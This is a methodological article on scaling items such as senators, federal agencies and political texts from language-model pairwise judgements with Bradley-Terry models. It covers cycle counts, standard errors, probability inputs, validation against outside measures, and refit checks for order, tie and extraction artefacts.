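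The team rescaled its scores to run from 0 to 1. This removes the effect of repeats only if they stretch every gap by the same proportion, as in the example with Cotton, Warren and Sanders. They don't when some pairs get mixed answers and others don't. Suppose the researcher compares only A with B and B with C, A beats B in 70% of calls, and B always beats C. B's rescaled score is 0.80 after 10 calls per pair and 0.86 after 100 calls with the same percentages, because the gap between B and C keeps growing.

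Rescaling also makes every score depend on the two most extreme items, whose positions usually depend most on the penalty. If the scores run from −5 to 5, an item at 0 becomes 0.50. If the top score rises to 7, the same item falls to 0.42, although its original score is still 0. Rescaling also removes the log-odds units. A gap of 1 in log-odds always implies a win probability of 73%, but a gap of 0.1 on a rescaled line could imply almost any win probability above 50%. Reporting the original range next to the rescaled scores lets readers convert them back.

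The spacing matters most when a researcher uses the scores in a further calculation. The senator study used its gun control scores to predict Republican votes on a 2022 gun safety law. The coefficient of 21.5 means that each 0.1 increase in the score multiplied the odds of a yes vote by about 8.6. This calculation treats 0.1 as the same amount of support everywhere on the scale.

### Counting cycles

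A circular triad is a set of three items whose answers form a cycle. In any other triad, one item beats both of the others. An item with s wins does so in s(s − 1)/2 triads, so for a complete set with one winner per pair,

circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

Five items contain ten triads. If their win totals are 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, then 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 triads are transitive and the other two are circular. Five items can have at most five circular triads, so the coefficient of consistency is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect order and close to 0 for a judge that picks winners at random over a long list, because about a quarter of the triads are then circular, which is close to the maximum.

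Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend this coefficient as an easy check that requires no correct answers. When only a random sample of pairs has been judged, cycles are counted among the triads for which all three answers exist. A sample of 40% of pairs contains only 6.4% of the triads, but that is still many triads when the list is long.

Cycles aren't necessarily evidence against a single dimension. If three items are spaced 1 apart and the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, its answers will form a cycle 12.7% of the time, or 2.8% if the items are spaced 2 apart. With one answer per pair, the number of three-item cycles also depends only on the win totals, which the Bradley-Terry fit reproduces whether or not the model is right.

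Repeated matchups are more informative because they can reveal cycles that the Bradley-Terry model can't explain. In that model, the odds that A beats C are the odds that A beats B multiplied by the odds that B beats C. A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is therefore exactly as likely as the reverse cycle. If repeated answers about three items keep forming the cycle in one direction, and position effects don't explain it, no set of three scores can fit those answers.

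Pokharel and colleagues make a different argument against the Bradley-Terry model, but their result is not evidence against it. They had three small open language models compare pairs of households that needed housing and pairs of patients in an emergency department. The share of circular triads stayed about constant as the number of items grew, whereas it fell in their simulation of a Bradley-Terry judge. The simulation added items at the ends of the scale, which produces more and more easy triads, while the real data consisted of random subsets of a single list. A random subset has the same expected share of circular triads as the full list, whatever produced the answers.

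Of the three models compared, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the most similar rankings from two separate samples of pairs on all four datasets, but it had the lowest consistency on three of them. A judge can apparently contradict itself in much the same way each time, so a stable ranking doesn't establish that a single dimension fits the judgements.

The contradictions in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* are stronger evidence against a single dimension, because random noise could not explain them. When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should hit, it chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The paper's statistical model, in which each answer comes from one of several complete rankings, often predicted held-out pairs better than a single ranking did, with the largest gains on moral choices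 and on the half-lives of atoms.

Such a mixture can ruin the spacing without producing an obvious error. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 American cities, two of the fitted rankings put Denver third, and the one with the most weight put it 41st. A single scale has to put Denver somewhere in between. If A is far above B in 60% of answers and far below it in the other 40%, the Bradley-Terry gap is only 0.41, as if the two items were nearly equal. The study has no independent evidence that its separate rankings are real, and it can't fully distinguish them from errors that are correlated across pairs.

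### How often language models give intransitive answers

Recent studies report very different rates:

| Judge | Items compared | Circular triads |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | Survey answers | 0.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Chatbot answers | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Chatbot answers | 20.9% to 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | Long answers to questions | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 | Long answers to questions | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Long answers to questions | 15.3% |

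The JEV figure is 639 circular triads out of the 82,160 possible with 80 answers, which gives a coefficient of consistency of 0.97. The bottom three rows come from *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which left out triads whose first two comparisons had already ruled out a cycle. Those rates would be lower as shares of all triads.

The rows for GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo come from *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), which averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders before counting cycles. GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rate was highest when the three chatbots were similar in quality, as noise around a single scale would produce. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was close to 25%, the rate for a judge that chooses at random, whichever chatbots it compared. Because cycle rates depend so much on how close the items are, readers can't use the table to rank judges that saw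 different items.

Rewording the question seems to help little. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that an earlier attempt with six prompt templates brought only limited improvement. Averaging over many questions helps more. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues combined the verdicts on all the instructions in their test set, no cycles remained among 20 chatbots. Studies of senators usually use a single question for each pair, so they don't get this benefit.

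Cycles also make it risky to compare every item with a single reference item. In the same study, the ranking of chatbots changed with the choice of reference. Comparing all pairs and fitting a Bradley-Terry model raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.950 to 0.964.

### Standard errors for comparisons

Standard software reports each score and its standard error relative to a reference item. With Lisa Murkowski fixed at 0, her standard error is 0, and every other senator's standard error measures the uncertainty in the gap between that senator and Murkowski. A reader can't combine two of these standard errors to compare two other senators, because both include the same uncertainty about Murkowski.

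Suppose 102 senators are equal and a judge whose answers are independent compares each pair once. Every senator except Murkowski then has a standard error of 0.28. Treating two of these errors as independent gives a standard error of 0.40 for the gap between the two senators, but the correct value is also 0.28. Quasi-standard errors solve this by giving each item its own figure, chosen so that squaring any two figures, adding them and taking the square root gives approximately the standard error of the gap. Here each senator, including Murkowski, gets 0.20.

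Wu reports 95% intervals based on quasi-standard errors for all 123 federal agencies. Two items can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. In the senator example, a gap of 0.55 is statistically significant, but the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 0.78. Wu also ran each matchup three times, so the intervals are too narrow if the repeats mostly agreed. They also cover only chance variation within one judge. The scales from Wu's three judges correlated at 0.87 to 0.92, so changing the judge would move some agencies further than chance alone would.

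### Ranks are least certain where scores are crowded

An item at the end of a scale often has a larger standard error than one in the middle, because one-sided matchups provide little information about distance, but its rank can still be more certain. For example, if an item in the middle has a quasi-standard error of 0.2 and nearby items are spaced 0.05 apart, its 95% interval is 0.78 wide and covers about 16 places. If an item at the end has a quasi-standard error of 0.4 and nearby items are spaced 0.5 apart, its interval is 1.57 wide but covers only about three places.

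Senators cluster within each party, so the most uncertain ranks are probably those of ordinary Democrats and ordinary Republicans rather than those of the few senators between the parties. On many other scales, most items are near the middle.

The matchup bootstrap also gives an interval for an item's rank, if the researcher records the rank in each refit. Another way to get an interval is to test the item against every other item. If, in a set of 102 senators, 30 score significantly higher than a given senator and 55 score significantly lower, that senator's rank is between 31st and 47th. Because this takes so many tests, the threshold for significance should be stricter.

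Without such intervals, differences in rank are hard to interpret. In the senator study, ranks differ by 8.31 places on average from those of DW-NOMINATE, a scale based on votes in Congress. Chance could explain some of that difference among senators with similar scores. It is much less likely to explain the difference for Chuck Grassley, who is the 48th most conservative senator on DW-NOMINATE and the 8th on the ChatGPT scale.

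If the judge never varies, these intervals are misleadingly narrow, because resampling a perfect order produces almost the same order every time.

### Probabilities in place of wins

If the judge returns a probability with its answer, the researcher can record that probability as a fraction of a win. A probability of 0.8 for A counts as 0.8 of a win for A and 0.2 for B. As long as no probability is exactly 0 or 1, every item has some share of a win against each opponent, and any connected design gives finite scores without a penalty.

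Probabilities also preserve differences that wins discard. If A beats B with probability 0.60 and C beats D with probability 0.99, the implied log-odds gaps are 0.41 and 4.60. Recording each result as a single win and fitting the pairs separately with the usual penalty makes both gaps 1.10. Xu, Ruis and colleagues used fractional wins in their Bradley-Terry fits because they found the estimates more accurate. Probabilities from both orders also let the researcher average the log-odds for each pair, which single wins don't allow.

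JEV's results suggest that stated probabilities can measure closeness even when the answers hardly vary. When the chosen option had a probability between 0.50 and 0.70, reversing the order of the two texts changed the winner in 11.5% of pairs. Between 0.70 and 0.85 the rate was 1.4%, and above 0.95 the winner changed in none of the 12,103 pairs.

Not every judge returns useful probabilities. When three models compared European parties by name, 74% of the probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 18% for JEV and 16% for the open model Qwen3.8-27B. OpenAI's service also omits unlikely tokens, so many of Luna's probabilities are exactly 0 or 1, which brings back separation. JEV rounds to two decimals, which turns any probability above 0.995 into 1, so gaps larger than about 5.3 can't be told apart.

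Overconfidence does less harm if it follows a simple pattern. For example, a judge that doubles all its log-odds doubles every gap but keeps the relative spacing the same, so a small set of human comparisons can correct the overall size. But a correction for one task may not suit another. On pairs of survey answers that people had also judged, Qwen's probabilities differed from the actual rate of agreement by an average of 0.011, compared with 0.071 for JEV and 0.145 for Luna. But on the party names, Qwen was less well calibrated than JEV, and its scale agreed least with expert placements.

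The probabilities also may not fit a single scale. If A is more likely than not to beat B, and B to beat C, the Bradley-Terry model requires A's probability of beating C to be at least as high as either of the other two. JEV favoured A over C in 98.4% of the triads tested, but gave that matchup a high enough probability in only 80.2%. Some of the failures may be tiny differences due to rounding or chance. Still, JEV's answers are a better guide to which item has more of the trait than to how much more it has.

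Standard errors have to be calculated differently when the data are probabilities. Ordinary software treats 0.8 of a win as if it came from random wins and losses, although the judge may return nearly the same 0.8 on every call. Resampling whole matchups captures the variation that matters, which is how far the probabilities for different pairs depart from the fitted scale.

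## Checking whether the ranking survives the artefacts

Researchers usually validate a finished scale by correlating it with an existing one. The ideology scores in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* correlate at 0.967 with DW-NOMINATE, a scale built from roll-call votes. The correlation falls to 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans.

### How two distant groups inflate a correlation

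Most of the overall correlation comes from the distance between the parties. If the parties are equal in size and spread, these three correlations imply that the party averages are about 5.2 within-party standard deviations apart. Shuffling the senators within each party would then lower the overall correlation only to about 0.87. Many readers would consider that a successful validation, although the shuffled scale would contain no information beyond party membership.

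Average rank differences need a similar baseline. The two scales differ by an average of 8.31 places, roughly half the 17 or so expected if two rankings of the 102 senators agreed only on party. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 34 places, so using them as the baseline would make the agreement within parties look stronger than it is.

Kendall's distance is easier to interpret than a correlation, which is why Remeli and Hardt (2026) prefer it in *Correct Looks Better*. It is the share of item pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders, so it is 0% for identical rankings and about 50% for unrelated ones. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of r corresponds to a distance of arccos(r)/π, with the angle in radians. Under this assumption, ChatGPT's scale and DW-NOMINATE differ on which senator is more conservative in about 18% of pairs of Democrats and 28% of pairs of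 Republicans.

A low correlation within a group doesn't prove that the new scale is wrong. Members of one party are close together, so even small random errors can change their order. The three runs matched closely, so chance variation in ChatGPT's answers can't explain much of the disagreement here. The remaining explanations are errors that recur in every run, errors in DW-NOMINATE, and differences in what the two scales measure.

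### Evidence that some of the disagreement is real

Bernie Sanders sometimes votes against the Democrats from the left, which moves him towards the centre of DW-NOMINATE. ChatGPT ranked Sanders as the most liberal senator and Elizabeth Warren second. The 1,110 political activists who compared senators in pairs in a 2021 survey also ranked these two as the most liberal.

Wu, Nagler and colleagues used the activists' answers and a scale based on campaign donations to study the disagreement. They calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely ChatGPT's scores follow one scale when the other two are held fixed:

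| Senators | Votes (DW-NOMINATE) | Activists' perceptions | Campaign donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Democrats | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Republicans | 0.47 | 0.68 | −0.36 |

Among Republicans, ChatGPT's scores agree with the activists in ways that votes and donations don't explain. Random errors wouldn't produce this pattern, and neither would a bias towards the start of the alphabet, unless the activists' scale had the same bias. When the team predicted the activists' scale from ChatGPT's scores and DW-NOMINATE together, removing ChatGPT's scores made the prediction significantly worse in both parties, but removing DW-NOMINATE didn't.

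This is good evidence that part of the disagreement within parties is real, but it doesn't show that individual senators are placed correctly. Senators who rank much further to the right on ChatGPT's scale than on DW-NOMINATE include Chuck Grassley, Mitch McConnell (2nd instead of 38th) and Lindsey Graham (11th instead of 45th). The team suggests that public support for Donald Trump and his nominees explains such differences. But all three are also among the best-known Republicans, and they would move in the same direction if ChatGPT rated famous senators as more extreme. The activists put Ted Cruz and Tom Cotton at the conservative end, whereas ChatGPT put Cotton and McConnell there.

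The negative figure for donations also needs an explanation. Among Republicans with similar votes and reputations among activists, ChatGPT gave less conservative scores to those with more conservative donors. The team notes this exception but doesn't explain it.

Predicting a later event within one party is a stronger test than an overall correlation. ChatGPT's training text ended in September 2021, and the gun control scores predicted which Republicans voted for the 2022 gun safety law, even after controlling for DW-NOMINATE. Party differences can't produce that result, and the model can't have memorised the votes. But the test covers only 45 senators, so the size of the relationship is very uncertain.

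### Scales compared with human judgements

Licht and colleagues made a particularly detailed comparison with human judgements. Online workers had already compared the texts in the study's three sets, judging fear in survey answers about immigration, negativity in campaign advertisements and grandstanding in congressional hearings. Licht and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the workers' answers and used those scores as the standard. They tested plain direct scores, weighted direct scores, pairwise comparisons and fine-tuning, which means training a model further on the human answers.

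Position bias probably doesn't explain why weighted scores did so well against pairwise comparisons. The team asked about each pair in four versions, covering both orders of the texts and both assignments of the labels "Text 1" and "Text 2", and averaged the probabilities.

One of the study's examples shows why the labels matter. With the labels in their usual places, the model preferred the same text in both orders, with probabilities of 99.6% and 80.3%. That pair would pass an ordinary swap test. But when the team kept the original order and switched only the labels, the probability for the same text fell to 30.1%. The average over all four versions was 68.8%. (The formula printed in the appendix reverses two of the four probabilities. Applied to this example, it would give 46% and the opposite winner, although the worked answer is correct.)

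Asking four versions of the question for each of the 9,489 pairs of advertisements that the workers had compared takes 37,956 questions, while scoring each advertisement directly takes 935.

Fine-tuning often did better than either kind of prompting. DeBERTa-v3-large, a small model from Microsoft, reached rank correlations of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.73 after training on 2,000 human comparisons from each dataset. These are close to the best weighted scores on the first two datasets and clearly better on the third. The trained model also scores each text separately, so there are no order effects, ties or prose answers to interpret. Fine-tuning is a strong option for researchers who can collect that many comparisons.

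The result also depended on the accuracy measure. With Qwen 2.5 72B and five worked examples, comparisons and weighted scores predicted the workers' individual choices equally well, at 77%, 81% and 67% on the three datasets, even though the weighted scores gave better rankings. Accuracy on single pairs is therefore a weak substitute for checking the finished scale.

Human scales contain errors as well. For the advertisements, direct ratings by experts correlated at 0.85 with the scores from the workers' comparisons. Qwen's weighted scores correlated more highly with both human measures, at 0.90 and 0.91, than those measures did with each other. The team also selected 60 pairs of immigration answers on which Qwen's weighted scores and the human scale strongly disagreed. Four people judged these pairs without knowing which method had ranked which text higher. Their majority verdict matched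 Qwen's order on 41 pairs and the human scale's on one, with no clear winner on 18. Two of the four were study authors and agreement among the four was modest, but the result is lopsided enough to suggest that many of the apparent errors were in the human scale.

DiGiuseppe and Flynn, in *Scaling Open-ended Survey Responses Using LLM-Paired Comparisons*, scaled written answers to a survey question about US interest rates by how much knowledge they showed. In the models they tested with more than 9 billion parameters, out of six in total, comparisons were more consistent than ratings from 0 to 10 and agreed with the choices of crowd workers who knew the subject well. The agreement is the more useful finding, since a model can be consistent but wrong. Licht and colleagues also found that comparisons beat plain ratings.

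### A scale of bill complexity that fell apart

Bussing, Howard and Lerner (2024), in *Can We Measure Legislative Complexity with LLMs?*, had people and GPT-4 judge which of two sections of US law was easier to understand. Each pair matched one of five reference sections, chosen to range from very simple to very complex, with a section drawn at random from a pool of 200 of similar length. The analysis covered 625 comparisons, each made by both the human coders and GPT-4.

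The team then tested which features of a section predicted whether it would be called easier. Each additional reference to the US Code lowered the log-odds of being called easier by 0.20 for the human coders and 0.18 for GPT-4. GPT-4 was clearly more likely to call a section easier if it delegated authority to an agency, but the human coders showed no significant tendency either way.

Similar coefficients don't show that the two scales rank the sections alike, and one result is a reason to be cautious about the coefficients themselves. Both people and GPT-4 were more likely to judge sections with more syllables per word as easier, the reverse of what readability formulas assume. A plausible reason is that the same five reference sections appear throughout the data. If a simple reference section contains long words, that section alone can produce this relationship.

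The team next tested GPT-4 on 22,425 random pairs without reference sections, drawn from a larger pool with more varied lengths. The relationships almost disappeared, with the coefficient for US Code references falling from −0.18 to −0.01. The model with the study's main complexity score has a deviance (a measure of misfit) of 31,081, barely better than the 31,088 from treating every answer as a coin toss.

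Bussing and colleagues conclude that comparisons need reference texts to anchor the scale. This is doubtful, because the Bradley-Terry model needs only a connected set of comparisons, which random pairs can provide. If GPT-4 does rate sections with many legal references as harder, random pairs should show it too. The collapse could instead have come from GPT-4 choosing mostly by position, or from a script that matched answers to the wrong texts. Alternatively, the five reference sections may have produced the original relationships. Running a swap test on a few hundred of the random pairs and reading some of the raw replies would help distinguish these explanations.

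### Federal agencies, and a trait with no outside measure

Wu compared the agency ideology scores with a 2014 survey of more than 1,500 federal executives. The correlations were 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.82 for Phi-4 and 0.80 for Mistral Small 3. All three scales also predicted which agencies had layoffs under the Department of Government Efficiency in 2025, after adjusting for budget and staff.

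The three judges may still share errors, including any that come from a common script. The overall correlations may also partly reflect the gap between distant groups, as with the senators. Llama put military and immigration agencies at the conservative end and several regulators at the liberal end. Correlations within a group, such as defence agencies or regulators, would be more informative.

Wu also used Llama to scale how far people see each agency as producing or spreading knowledge. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health ranked highest, which is sensible, but there was no earlier measure to compare the ranking with. Wu recommends replacing an expert survey this way only when theory gives a reason to study the trait and it is too late to run one. Researchers in that situation have to rely heavily on whether the result survives changes in procedure.

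Outside checks are easiest when the right ranking is known. Remeli and Hardt ranked between 10 and 27 language models on each of five benchmarks by having gpt-oss-20b compare their answers without seeing the correct ones. On four benchmarks, the ranking differed from the true accuracy ranking on 6% to 9% of pairs. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it differed on 20% of pairs, compared with 38% for a ranking based on the same judge marking each answer right or wrong. Adding terms for style and for the judge's preference for its own model family changed the rankings very little.

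These results are encouraging, but scaling senators is harder. Each model's score in that study combined judgements on more than 100 questions, so errors on single questions could average out. The study also left out models whose accuracies were less than 1 percentage point apart, although it found that this filter had a limited effect.

The studies that scaled political or survey material give very uneven accounts of their procedures:

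| Items scaled | Order | Ties | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators | Not reported | Half a win each | Second prompt, with some labels fixed by hand |
| Political texts | Both orders, with labels both ways | Not allowed | Probabilities of "1" and "2" |
| Survey answers | Not in the abstract | Not in the abstract | Not in the abstract |
| Bill sections | Not in the main text | Not in the main text | Not in the main text |
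| Federal agencies | Not in the main text | Half a win each | Not in the main text |

### Refitting the scale

A researcher can test a scale by refitting it with one decision changed at a time. This requires a file with one row per call, containing the two items, their order, the wording, the run number, the raw reply and the extracted label. The researcher should choose the main analysis before seeing any results, so that the refits don't become a search for the most attractive scale.

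The order check refits the scores twice, first using only the calls in which the names appear in list order, then using only the reversed calls. Mercer's pairwiseLLM package can build the two sets. If there is a position effect, the difference between an item's two scores changes steadily along the list. For 102 senators and a position effect of 0.5, the difference goes from about +1 for the first name to about −1 for the last. Scores from the main version, which uses both orders and includes an order term, should fall between those from the two refits.

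In this comparison, a high overall correlation can hide disagreement within each party. Suppose the scores within each party have a standard deviation of 1, the party averages are 5.2 apart, and ideology is unrelated to alphabetical order. With a position effect of 0.5 and no other errors, the two one-order scales would correlate at 0.98 overall. Within each party, they would correlate at about 0.85 and order about 18% of pairs differently.

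The next check compares the results when ties are dropped with the results when each tie counts as half a win for each side. If one party's scores move closer together under half-wins while the other party's hardly change, the first party's ties are worth examining. Other tie rules can also change the scores. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* enters each tie as two comparisons, one won by each side, which gives a tie twice the weight of an ordinary answer. If A beats B twice and ties twice, half-wins give a record of 3 to 1 and a gap of 1.10, while the two-comparison rule gives 4 to 2 and a gap of 0.69.

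To check whether the ranking depends on answer extraction, the researcher should run a second extractor on the same saved replies, preferably one that uses a different method, and refit the scale with the new labels. The researcher can also read the replies on which the two extractors disagree. Collecting new answers in another format is a broader test, since it may change the judgements too. *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such a test with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models chose between twelve tasks, either in free text that a second model read or in structured output that forced a choice. Each task stayed on the same side of doing nothing in both formats, but some scores changed substantially in size. In free text, both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, which made those tasks' scores much less certain.

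If the answers are repeatable, dropping the repeats and keeping one call per matchup in each order should leave the ranking almost unchanged. Ordinary standard errors will grow, but standard errors from resampling whole matchups should change much less. If the gaps between items also shrink, the number of repeats was affecting the scale through the penalty.

**Wording.** The last refit uses the opposite question, such as "more liberal" instead of "more conservative", and reverses the signs of the scores. It should include pairs within each party, which the check in the senator study left out. A judge that tends to name the more famous senator under either wording will push that senator to the right under one and to the left under the other. The check won't detect a judge that treats famous Republicans as more conservative and famous Democrats as more liberal, because that error is the same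 under both wordings. Each pair should also be presented in both orders under each wording, since a position effect can otherwise make the two scales differ.

Rankings will differ somewhat between refits by chance, especially when each refit uses half the data. To measure this variation, the researcher can randomly assign one of each matchup's two orders to the first half and the other to the second, then fit a scale to each half. Repeating this 200 times gives the range of Kendall's distances between the two scales that would be normal without a position effect. If the distance between the list-order and reversed scales is larger than 95% of these, order is probably affecting the ranking.

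The results should include Kendall's distance within each group, the largest change in rank and the item it belongs to, because a small average change can hide one badly misplaced senator.

### The effect on later regressions

Researchers often use a scale as a variable in another analysis, and they should repeat that analysis with every refit. In the regression of Republican votes on the gun safety law, the coefficient of 21.5 has a standard error of 8.3. If a refit lowered the coefficient by a quarter and left the standard error unchanged, the result would no longer be significant at the 5% level. The coefficient can also change just because a refit stretched or compressed the scores, so comparing the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in the score is better.

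Errors in a control variable can make another variable look more important. In Wu's study, adjusting for ideology reduced the coefficient linking knowledge scores to layoffs from 5.00 to 3.21, with a standard error of 1.34. If the ideology scores contain errors, the adjustment is probably incomplete and 3.21 may be too high. Both sets of scores came from Llama, so they could also share a bias from the order of the agencies. Alphabetical order wouldn't be neutral, because many related agencies have names that start with the same words.

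Wu also ran the regression with the 2014 survey in place of Llama's ideology scores and got a coefficient of 2.98 with the same standard error. This check is valuable because the survey's errors have a different source. But the coefficient would lose significance if it fell by about another 12%, so refits of the knowledge scale itself would be worthwhile.

### Signs of each artefact

Several artefacts leave a recognisable pattern in the scores, although some patterns have more than one possible cause:

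| Artefact | Signature in the scores | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Position effect with a fixed list order | Scores drift along the list | Plot the difference between list-order and reversed fits against list place |
| Both orders pooled without an order term | Small gaps shrink the most | Add an order term |
| Preference for a label such as "1" | May look like a position effect or leave no trace in a swap test | Switch the labels separately from the order |
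| Repeats treated as independent | Standard errors are too small | Keep one call per matchup, or resample whole matchups |
| Random extraction errors | Items at the extremes move inward | Use a second extractor and hand-labelled replies |
| Unreadable replies counted as wins for the first item | An apparent position effect that is larger for lopsided pairs | Count unreadable replies separately and compare close with distant pairs |
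| Extraction errors tied to one item | One item is out of place | Compare error rates by item |
| Ties concentrated in one group | That group is compressed | Count ties by group, then drop them and refit |
| Refusals recorded as ties | Items that the judge avoids comparing move towards their opponents | Give refusals their own label |
| One-sided results between groups | The gap between groups depends on the penalty and the number of calls | Count wins in each direction and change the penalty |
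| Famous items named whatever the question | Famous items move when the wording is reversed | Ask the opposite question in both orders |

### What a paper should report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the procedure and judge how much it affected the result. A paper that scales items with a language model should report:

- The exact model version, the dates of the calls, the temperature and reasoning settings, and the full text of every prompt, including the one used for extraction. Wu considers an earlier scale of federal agencies impossible to reproduce because it used an unknown version of GPT-4.
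- How the researcher chose the pairs and their order, and how many calls each pair received.
- Swap consistency, with flips towards the first and second position counted separately.
- The number of ties, refusals and unreadable replies in each group and order, and how the fit treated them.
- The extraction error table and the size of the hand-labelled sample behind it.
- The fitting method, including any order term, penalty or prior, and the range of the scores before rescaling.
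- Standard errors that treat the matchup as the unit of evidence.
- Correlations with outside measures within each important group as well as overall, with the number of items in each.
- The rank changes and regression results from every refit, including the unfavourable ones.

The most useful addition is the file of calls, with the raw replies and the code. Readers can then try refits the researcher didn't think of and resolve small discrepancies. For example, Licht and colleagues released their code and data, so readers can settle the discrepancy caused by a misprinted formula in their appendix.
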